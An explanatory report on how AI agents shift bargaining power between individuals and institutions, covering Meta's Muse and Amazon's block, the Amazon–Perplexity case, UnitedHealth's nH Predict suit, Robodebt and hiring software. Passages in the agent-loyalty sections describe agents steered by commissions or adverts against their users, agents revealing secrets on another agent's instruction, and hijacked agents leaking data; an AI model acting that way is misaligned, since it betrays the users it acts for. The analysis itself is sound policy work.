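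None of the experiments described here tested a company's own agent, using the company's records, against agents acting for its customers. An insurer could run such a test when policies came up for renewal, randomly assigning customers to use no agent, a free agent or the best agent available. The insurer's agent would have all the company's information about half of the customers in each group, but only what a new applicant would have to disclose about the other half.

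The test could show whether customers pay more because of weaker agents or because of the insurer's records, which call for different remedies. If customers with the best agent paid less than those with the free one, even when the insurer had its full records, the quality of the agent would matter and vouchers for better agents could help. If both groups paid about the same, and both paid much less once the insurer lost access to its records, the main problem would be the insurer's data, and limiting what it could use would help more than a better agent.

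As well as prices, the researchers would need to record how much cover each customer got, how much it cost to insure her, how many deals failed and how much of her own time she spent. If premiums for similar customers had a standard deviation of $100, about 1,600 people in each of the six groups would usually be enough to detect a $10 difference between any two groups. A national insurer could easily find the total of just under 10,000 people, though comparing the effects of data on different agents would take several times as many. The test should also run for more than one renewal, because the insurer might change its tactics once it learned to recognise customers' agents.

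An insurer would have little reason to publish evidence that it charged customers more when they had worse agents. A consumer organisation could do half of the test without the insurer's permission, by giving different agents to randomly chosen members and comparing their renewal prices. The organisation couldn't control what the insurer knew, and the insurer might block the agents, but the test could measure how much a better agent saves real customers.

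## Who controls the agent that acts for an individual

An insurer could block its customers' agents from logging in. An agent that did get in might not be working only for the customer, because its provider may also earn money from insurers. A personal agent's skill therefore helps its user only if the institution lets the agent in and the agent acts in the user's interest.

### Which shops let Muse in

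Meta released its AI agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. A week later it was the top free app in Apple's American store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. According to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*, Muse asks the user to approve a purchase, then pays with a single-use card number so that the shop never sees the user's real one.

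Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Anyone who sent the agent there saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Meta had declined a request to leave Amazon out of Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon complained that Muse scraped data from customers' accounts, appeared to capture and store their login details, and didn't identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them, which answers the complaint about login details but not the one about identification.

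Amazon argues that an app that offers to buy from other businesses should respect their decision not to take part, just as a food delivery app should respect a restaurant's. It says that its own agent for buying from other companies' websites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app puts its own fees and drivers between the restaurant and the diner, but a diner who sends a friend to collect her dinner doesn't need the restaurant's permission. Muse is like the friend in that it follows one person's instructions, and like the delivery app in that it belongs to a company with millions of users.

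Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents out. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and agents can skip the adverts. Suppose Amazon makes $3 on an order and another $2 from sellers who paid to show the shopper their products. If Muse places the order, those sellers get nothing for their $2 and will eventually stop paying. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that outside agents would have to provide a good customer experience and a "fair exchange of value", according to Inside Retail's *Who makes the cut when Meta's Muse AI goes shopping?*. Amazon and Meta have held talks since the block.

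Shopify, whose software runs many businesses' online shops, took the opposite approach and announced a partnership with Meta on 21 September, the day after Amazon's block began. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* describes a separate set of checkout tools for agents that run in a buyer's browser. The tools let an agent inspect the order, change details such as the address, and place the order once the buyer has authorised it. Shopify also shares eligible shops' products with new AI shopping services by default, as Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* explains. Shop owners can opt out, and the main services charge them no fees for now.

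Walmart lets Muse fill a basket and pay, and Inside Retail's *Is Meta's Muse the next big shopping tool?* reports that Gap and Sephora have also connected to it. Ruslan Kogan, whose Australian online shop is another partner, says his company gains customers when people compare prices. Shops with low prices have a good reason to admit agents, and their success could put pressure on Amazon. That pressure is probably weak so far because few people buy through agents. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* predicts that blocking Muse will have little effect on Amazon's total sales.

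An agent can also miss a shop's best offer even when it can access the shop's website. Kelly Slessor, who runs an AI company for retailers, imagines two shops selling the same Adidas trainers. The cheaper price depends on a discount code in a homepage banner that the agent can't read, so it recommends the more expensive pair.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

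On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, by continuing to access those systems after Amazon told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

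The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the shopper's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore held that the shopper was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

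The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision on the grounds that users operate the tool. But the court limited its ruling to computer-access law and the facts of this case. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. If the shopper is the one visiting the site, she may also be the one breaking its terms when her agent logs in. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. Amazon might not need to, since closing a customer's account would be a simpler penalty.

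The ruling may help Muse less than it helped Comet. Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated by software) that Meta provides for each user. If requests to a shop come from Meta's computers instead of the user's, a court might decide that Meta is accessing the shop.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents and are best placed to do so (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The concern is serious because a hijacked agent could place orders or leak a customer's data, but it is a better argument for safety requirements than for a ban on all outside agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

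Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law. At a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge narrowed the lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Neither company has won the case, and no American appeals court has decided whether a shop may use its terms to keep out a customer's agent.

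### How else firms could respond

Firms have more choices than admitting agents or blocking them. Some of these responses have already happened, and others are predictions.

| Response | Observed or predicted | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Block agents | Observed | Amazon blocks Muse, and Adidas has reportedly moved to stop agents from buying |
| Require agents to identify themselves | Observed | Amazon's terms |
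| Build a separate checkout | Observed | Shopify's tools for agents |
| Demand payment for access | Possible | Jassy's "fair exchange of value", which he did not define |
| Charge agents different prices | Predicted | The Business Times |
| Give agents slower delivery or fewer options | Predicted | The Business Times |

Businesses have a good reason to check identities. In *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, Birnbaum (2026) argues that most businesses can't reliably tell whether they are dealing with a customer, her authorised agent or an impostor. Birnbaum, who runs a customer-service technology company, advises businesses to verify agents instead of blocking them. He also warns that thousands of agents making legitimate requests could overwhelm a support team.

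A shop that can recognise agents can treat them worse, for example by charging them more. An agent that compares ten shops will avoid one that adds a surcharge, so a shop with competitors may do better to offer agents a discount, as insurers do for customers who shop around. A surcharge is more likely from a company whose customers have no alternative.

### Who pays the agent's provider

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, one for $100 and the other for $110, and the second pays the agent's provider an $8 commission per sale. If the agent chooses the second shop, its user loses $10 and its provider gains $8. Over a million such purchases, that adds up to $10 million lost by users and $8 million gained by the provider. A subscription fee wouldn't remove this incentive, because the provider could still collect the commission.

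Advertising creates a similar conflict even if the provider earns nothing from the sale. The earlier experiment with sponsored books showed that a chatbot can strongly steer shoppers when a company instructs it to.

A provider that also works for the merchant could do more damage to a user's bargaining position. If it told the merchant the most the user would pay, and the merchant could make a final offer, she might be better off with no agent.

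Charging for access could create the same conflict. If Amazon charged Meta $2 an order to replace lost advertising revenue, Meta would have to absorb the cost, charge users or find someone else to pay, since Muse is mostly free. The obvious candidates would be shops that wanted Muse to recommend them. An agent whose developer pays for access to every shop could therefore be less loyal to its users than one that some shops block.

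Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its advertising systems. That promise limits what advertisers can learn through Muse, but it doesn't rule out payments for recommendations. Meta has sold adverts for years to some of the retailers it now wants to work with Muse. This doesn't show that Muse favours them, but users would find it hard to check whether it does.

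Other assistants face the same problem. In January 2026, OpenAI was planning to put adverts in the free version of ChatGPT, which raised the question of whether advertisers' spending would influence its answers (Swant, 2026, *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws*). Google was testing "Direct Offers", which let shops give discounts to people using its AI shopping tools.

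### Google's Universal Commerce Protocol

Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol the same month. This shared standard lets an AI agent connect directly to a shop's systems and get current prices, which may reflect stock levels, discounts and loyalty schemes. Shopify's checkout tools also use it. An agent with this connection should make fewer mistakes because it doesn't have to work out prices from screenshots. Shops that adopt the standard have chosen to give agents access.

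Critics worry about Google's position between buyers and sellers. Lindsay Owens, who heads Groundwork Collaborative, read Google's guidance for developers and warned that combining chatbots, search, advertising data and conversations could make personalised pricing harder to see. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, sees a conflict of interest because Google could control the screen where people buy, sellers' access to that screen and the advertising system.

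Google replied that the standard only ensures that prices in its AI tools match retailers' own listings. It said it prohibits shops from showing higher prices on Google than on their own websites, and that Direct Offers can only lower a price.

Google's rule would stop shops from charging people extra for using its assistant, but it would still allow personalised discounts. Suppose a shop lists a coat at $120 everywhere and offers $20 off through the assistant to people it expects to hesitate. Keen customers would then pay $20 more than hesitant ones without the shop breaking the rule. The shop might even have raised the list price from $110 to pay for the discounts. Swant points out that Google didn't say what data determine who sees an offer.

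The critics were describing possible abuses, not ones they had observed. Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, told Swant that Google's new sales tool wouldn't be very different from search advertising and that it was too soon to call it deceptive. She also criticised Google's past labelling of adverts. Her comparison is less reassuring for an agent that buys things itself, because a search user can scroll past a sponsored result, while an agent's user may see only the product the agent chose.

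New York requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices, but it is unclear whether the rule covers a price that one machine sends to another.

### How to keep an agent loyal

The Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for their clients while respecting fair outcomes. NDTV Profit says Anthropic is considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how much it should trust other AI systems without becoming too suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

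A legal duty of loyalty is the most direct remedy for a conflict of interest. American stockbrokers, for example, must seek the best available price for their clients. Anthropic's researchers make this comparison in their report on the book exchange, according to Realtid. A similar duty would forbid an agent's provider from sending the headphone buyer to the $110 shop to earn a commission. It wouldn't require shops to give the agent access, and it would be hard to enforce if users didn't notice their losses. Regulators could test for bias by giving an agent the same shopping task many times and changing only the commission.

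The duty of loyalty would have to fall on the provider, because an AI system isn't a legal person. Providers may resist by arguing that the agent is only the user's tool, an argument that helped Perplexity in court. But that dispute was about access, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other contexts, so the case doesn't settle whether providers owe users loyalty.

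A lawyer generally can't represent both sides of a dispute, but an insurer and its customer may both use agents built on the same company's model. Banning this would be impractical because so few companies supply the best models, so the law would probably have to require that the two sides' data and instructions be kept strictly separate. A lawyer's duty to be fair to the other side is also limited, since lawyers mustn't lie to it but needn't give it half the gains from a deal. An agent that split the gains evenly would put its user at a disadvantage against an insurer whose agent didn't.

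Certification would test an agent before it acted for the public. Anthropic's researchers suggest an equivalent of the licensing exams that brokers take, plus a check that the agent has understood its client. Such tests could catch an incompetent agent, or one that reveals secrets when another agent tells it to. They could also address some of Amazon's security concerns. But a provider could sign an advertising deal after its agent passed, so keeping the agent loyal to its client would require repeated checks.

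Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares this to the mandate in French law, which since 1804 has let one person act for another only within agreed limits. A signed mandate could show a shop that the customer had authorised her agent, and help establish who was responsible if it bought the wrong thing. The agent could still be disloyal within those limits, since an instruction to spend up to $110 on headphones would let it buy from either shop. The $110 limit would also have to stay hidden from the seller, who would otherwise learn the most she would pay.

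No mandate can cover every decision, either. Slessor's assistant booked her a hair appointment and declined a $76.50 extra without asking her. She might have been glad, but an agent with the same freedom could have accepted the extra.

Portability would let a user take her agent's record of her preferences and past dealings to another provider. This would make it easier to leave an agent she distrusted or found too expensive. It would do little to protect her from a bias she hadn't noticed, and each transfer would create another copy of information that sellers want.

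A public agent funded by taxes, without advertising or commissions, would give its provider no commercial reason to favour a merchant. Amazon could still block it. Users might also doubt the agent's loyalty in a dispute with the government, for instance over a refused benefit. Public defenders are a partial precedent. The state pays them to oppose its own prosecutors, but it can also weaken them by cutting their budgets.

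None of these remedies guarantees agents access to shops, so a law could require large shops to admit any agent that passes a security test, provided its supplier accepts a duty of loyalty to users and takes no money from merchants. Shops would lose some advertising income and might raise prices to recover it. Suppliers would have to charge users or find public funding, so a free agent like Muse might not qualify unless Meta was willing to run it at a loss.

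## What happens when people cannot take their business elsewhere

A loyal AI agent that can log in to every insurer's website can find a customer a cheaper policy, but it can't find a second insurer to pay for treatment that a patient's current insurer has refused. When people have nowhere else to go, the institution risks less by using its advantage over them.

Suppose a company earns $400 a year from each of 1,000 customers and could use an AI system to take another $100 from each. If 300 customers leave, it gains $70,000 from the rest but loses $120,000, so it ends up $50,000 worse off. If only 20 can leave, it gains $98,000 and loses $8,000. The system is profitable only if fewer than one in five customers leave.

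The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Drivers who depend on one platform for their income have little exit, and a sick patient, a benefits claimant or a defendant in court may have none. Their position depends on how hard or risky it is for them to complain and whether anybody can make the institution respond.

### An algorithm and a nursing home stay

In January 2026, a third of insured American adults said an insurer had refused in the past two years to cover care their doctor prescribed, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. A patient who is denied coverage can change insurers, but the new insurer won't pay for the weeks of care the old one rejected.

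The best-known lawsuit about AI and such refusals concerns UnitedHealth, the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate, from similar earlier patients, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

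The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. According to the complaint, managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted, and disciplined staff who departed from it. The complaint also alleges that staff refused to show patients the program's reports, calling them proprietary.

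UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. Only naviHealth's medical directors, about 122 doctors, can refuse it, and the company says they apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on the program. But coordinators use the program to help decide when to review a patient's case. A prediction of a short stay could therefore lead to an earlier review, at which the patient's coverage might end, even if a doctor made that decision independently.

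The case has moved slowly. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the other two, both contract claims, to continue. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

Patients must normally complete a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage, which ended the process before a court could review it. The judge had to treat these allegations as true at that point in the case, and he excused the plaintiffs because of them. If the second allegation is true, UnitedHealth was doing what frequent litigants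 have long done, which is to settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them.

In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the program, but let it withhold the source code and underlying data (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures as well as its software, and any of these could have raised the rate. The order did not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage.

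The court has not yet certified a class, so the case does not yet cover other patients. Under the May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the trial would start no earlier than December 2027, and the court has since begun to move other deadlines. Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that members of a third insurer, Cigna, want to represent a class of 3 million people in a case about a different automated tool.

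### How many refusals patients reverse

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth kept refusing valid claims because only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, although more than 90 percent of those who appeal win. UnitedHealth denies both figures, which also describe different groups of people. The 0.2 percent comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers insurance that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers in those plans upheld 59 percent of the refusals that people appealed. The plaintiffs give no source for the 90 percent, and UnitedHealth's lawyers suggest in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it reflects the whole Medicare Advantage market.

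KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) provides better figures for that market, using data that insurers must report on prior authorisation (approval before treatment). The table shows how many of every 1,000 refusals patients would reverse at different rates.

| Basis | Share appealed | Share of appeals won | Reversals per 1,000 refusals |
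|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' allegation | 0.2% | 90% | About 2 |
| Marketplace plans, 2021 | Under 0.2% | 41% | Under 1 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 93 |
| Hypothetical | 40% | 90% | 360 |

The real Medicare Advantage figure is about 50 times the alleged one, but even at that rate more than 900 refusals would still stand. The data cover every kind of treatment, so the figure for nursing home stays could differ. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found that about 95 percent of appeals over those stays succeeded, and 97 percent where naviHealth had handled the request.

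A high success rate on appeal doesn't show that most refusals are wrong. People who appeal now may have stronger cases, or doctors who are more willing to help them. Some win because they supply a document that was missing the first time, as KFF points out. Suppose the 11.5 percent who appealed in 2024 still won 80.7 percent of the time, but the extra people needed to raise the appeal rate to 40 percent won only 40 percent of the time. Appeals would then reverse about 207 refusals per 1,000 instead of 360.

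Refusal rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth refused 12.8 percent of requests in 2024, the highest share of any large insurer, while Humana refused 5.8 percent. But UnitedHealth handled only 1.0 request per member and Humana 2.2, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members.

The appeal rate matters most for an insurer's incentives. Suppose all 1,000 refusals were wrong and each saved the insurer $10,000. If patients reversed 2 of them on appeal, the insurer would keep $9.98 million that it owed. If they reversed 360, it would still keep $6.4 million, because losing an appeal only makes it pay what it already owed. More appeals alone would not make wrongful refusals unprofitable, but they would make penalties far more effective. A fine of about $18,000 per reversal would wipe out the gain if patients reversed 360 refusals, but the fine would have to be about $5 million per reversal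 if they reversed only 2.

### Appeals written with AI

Several services now use AI to write appeals. A patient uploads the refusal letter, and the software drafts a reply that cites her policy, her medical history and relevant research. One company, Claimable, charges about $40 and has claimed a success rate above 80 percent. Even if accurate, that is about the same as the rate for Medicare Advantage appeals in general, so it doesn't show that AI writes more persuasive letters. The comparison is rough, because Claimable's customers have different insurance and illnesses. The larger benefit may be that more people appeal.

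National figures don't yet show a surge in appeals. The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that patients appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, then slipped to 11.5 percent in 2024. Newer tools may have changed this since. The best evidence on outcomes still comes from Shin and colleagues' study of complaints about financial companies, and no comparable study seems to exist for health insurance.

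Delay also limits what a good letter can do. A patient who wins after three weeks may already have gone home too early or spent her savings on care. Insurers have used predictive software for years and can apply it to every member. AI has therefore probably widened the gap between insurers and patients so far, although no court has found that nH Predict caused a wrongful refusal. Cheap appeals could narrow the gap if far more patients filed them.

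### Benefits agencies that demanded proof

A claimant who is dissatisfied with a welfare agency can't switch to another one. Two scandals from the 2010s show what an agency can do to people in that position with very simple technology.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the agency often had only an annual figure from the tax office, so its system spread that figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and conclude that she owed money. People in her position then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were several years old.

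The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Tribunal members began ruling against the averaging method in individual cases in 2017. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered whether the method was lawful, and the rulings weren't public. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case. Refunds followed, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

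The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits between about 2005 and 2019. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to demand a whole year's benefit back, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, but officials often didn't tell them what was missing. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still working out compensation for many of them.

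Neither scandal depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's central error was a simple averaging calculation. The Dutch authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, but the ruinous demands came from a rule that officials and judges applied themselves. An institution that can take people's money first and make them prove their innocence afterwards can therefore harm them badly without knowing more or arguing better than they do. This weakens the claim that AI creates the danger. It also means that better AI wouldn't remove it, since a more accurate system could enforce an unfair rule more thoroughly. A personal AI agent could have spotted the averaging error in seconds, but the claimant would still have needed someone with the authority to cancel the debt.

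In January 2026, the US federal agency that runs Medicare began a trial called WISeR in six states. Companies use AI and other technology to review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for severe wounds. Traditional Medicare had previously required approval for very little. The agency chose services that it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste. It has some reason to expect savings, because an earlier prior authorisation programme for ambulance journeys saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF.

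Under WISeR, a licensed clinician must make any refusal, a safeguard that Robodebt lacked. But the agency pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when they refuse more. Patients' appeals may do little to limit refusals. In 2022, patients and their doctors appealed 6.4 percent of refusals under traditional Medicare's existing programmes and won 28.7 percent of those appeals, or about 18 reversals per 1,000 refusals.

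Automation clearly widened the power gap between individuals and institutions in Australia and the Netherlands. It is too early to say the same of newer AI in public agencies, because we can tell from a launch and a payment formula what might go wrong, but not how often it does.

### One screening system, many employers

A job applicant can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers use the same screening software. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of an interview at each of 20 companies. If they judge her independently, she has an 88 percent chance of at least one interview. If they all use one system that gives her the same result every time, her chance remains 10 percent. With real employers, her chance falls between the two, because they set different requirements and many keep people involved in screening.

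Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, raises this problem. Mobley says more than 100 employers using the software rejected him, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal judge in California preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

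Laboratory tests show the concern is reasonable. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models rank more than 500 CVs for real job descriptions, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests. These were research models, and a commercial product might do better or worse.

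Automation can also help applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment company randomly assigned them to an interview with a person or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers, and more of them were still in the job after a month. When the company gave some applicants a choice, 78 percent chose the AI. These results may not apply to software that rejects a CV before anyone has read it, because an interview gives the applicant a chance to speak.

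Applicants have meanwhile used AI to write more applications, which has made each one less valuable. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined cover letters on Freelancer.com. Before language models, a letter tailored to the job showed effort, and employers would pay more to hire its writer. Once AI could write such letters for everyone, they stopped being informative. Using an economic model, Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

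AI has shifted opportunities from some job applicants to others, but there is little sign that it has strengthened applicants as a group against employers. An employer that receives 1,000 similar cover letters has a reason to buy more screening software, and an applicant who expects a machine to reject her has a reason to send more letters. The employer at least ends up with a shortlist, so the power gap has probably widened somewhat, though nobody has measured it in pay or in time spent looking for work.

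### Going to court without a lawyer

Someone whose landlord or lender sues her can't avoid the dispute, but many defendants don't respond. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that more than 70 percent of American debt collection lawsuits ended in default judgments, which courts usually grant because the defendant hasn't replied or appeared. As with insurance appeals, an AI system could make a difference just by helping people respond, even if its arguments were mediocre.

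Some people have done well with this help. NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in California, lost her eviction case at trial, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare her own appeal. She won and avoided about $73,000 in penalties and overdue rent. People who lose are less likely to tell reporters about it, so such stories are weak evidence of how often AI helps.

The errors are easier to count. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, had passed 500 court cases involving AI-invented material by the end of 2025. Lawyers were responsible for some of these, and people representing themselves for many others. In a British case from 2023, Felicity Harber cited nine non-existent decisions while challenging a tax penalty of about £3,265. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false, but she lost. People without lawyers aren't always the weaker party.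 In Missouri in 2024, Jonathan Karlen, an employer representing himself, appealed against a judgment for unpaid wages with a brief in which 22 of the 24 cited cases were fictitious. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his former employee's legal costs.

A court case invented by AI does more harm to someone without a lawyer because she may not know how to check it. She can also damage a good claim by burying it among bad ones. Courts have responded with new rules. Canada's Federal Court requires people to declare AI-generated text in their documents, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales bars the use of generative AI to write affidavits. These rules protect the other side and the court's time, but they also add a requirement that an inexperienced person may miss.

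AI can shift costs onto institutions as well. A tenant can now produce a 40-page filing in an evening, and her landlord may have to pay a lawyer for several hours to answer it. That gives tenants some bargaining power, even when their arguments are weak or their claims are baseless. Landlords and debt collectors can use the same tools to file more lawsuits, and they already know which forms the court requires.

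Of the settings considered here, AI has most plausibly narrowed the gap in court, because many people there previously had no help. So far, it has mainly helped them take part. To find out whether they also win more often or settle on better terms, researchers would need to compare similar cases with and without AI help, including cases where the defendant would otherwise never have replied.

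## Whether losses of bargaining power build up or get corrected

A patient who wins her appeal gets her treatment, but her insurer can go on refusing the same treatment to everyone who doesn't appeal. To correct the harm for everybody, a law, a competitor or an organised group of customers has to make the insurer change its practice. The harm stays limited if such corrections happen faster than institutions find new advantages. Otherwise, each loss could make the next one harder to undo.

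### How one loss could lead to the next

Institutions can learn from each transaction, as when an insurer uses a customer's response to an offer to better predict how similar customers will respond. The best evidence that such records are valuable comes from research on persuasion, where Hackenburg and colleagues used past conversations to make a small model much more persuasive. But each additional record helps less than the one before. Halving the error in an estimate usually takes four times as many observations, so an insurer that needs 100,000 customers to detect a one-point difference between two offers would need 400,000 to detect a half-point difference.

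Companies can also spend some of their gains on defending the rules that made those gains possible. Swant writes that DoorDash, Verizon and United Airlines reportedly opposed a 2025 Colorado bill that would have banned the use of personal data to set prices and wages. The best-known evidence on political influence in general is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions. They found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on policy after accounting for those of rich Americans and organised interest groups. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class agree on most of these questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted anyway. The study also doesn't show that the influence of the rich grew over time, as it would have if losses of bargaining power were compounding.

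Personalised terms can keep people from seeing that they share a grievance. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent, but drivers could show this only once 258 of them had pooled their records. Instacart's shoppers likewise had to compare screenshots to see that they were paying different prices. The evidence for this force is stronger than for the others because no driver or shopper could have found the pattern alone, although a few hundred people were enough to find it.

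Finally, institutions may come to need people's work less. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025), Matt Prewitt of the RadicalxChange Foundation writes that living standards in industrialising countries fell for decades during the Industrial Revolution, partly because workers became more interchangeable and so lost bargaining power. Many historians of Britain think wages stagnated rather than fell. Workers later recovered with the help of unions and the vote, so such a loss can last for generations and still be reversible. But factories needed workers throughout that period. In the scenario of *Gradual Disempowerment*, they would not, and workers would lose both their wages and their main means of recovery. This force could do the most damage, but there is little direct evidence for it because no economy has yet stopped depending on most people's work.

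### An illustration of erosion and correction

The rates in this illustration are invented. Individuals start with half of the surplus from their dealings with institutions. Each year they lose a fraction *e* of the share they still have, as institutions find new advantages. They also regain a fraction *c* of the shortfall, meaning the gap between their current share and the original half, through laws, competition and protest. Their share stops changing when the two amounts are equal:

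*e* × share = *c* × (50% − share)

If *c* is 10% and *e* is 5%, the share settles at 33%. At that level, individuals lose 5% of 33, or about 1.7 percentage points a year, and regain 10% of a 17-point shortfall, which is also about 1.7 points. If *e* doubles to 10%, individuals end up worse off, but their share still stops falling at 25%.

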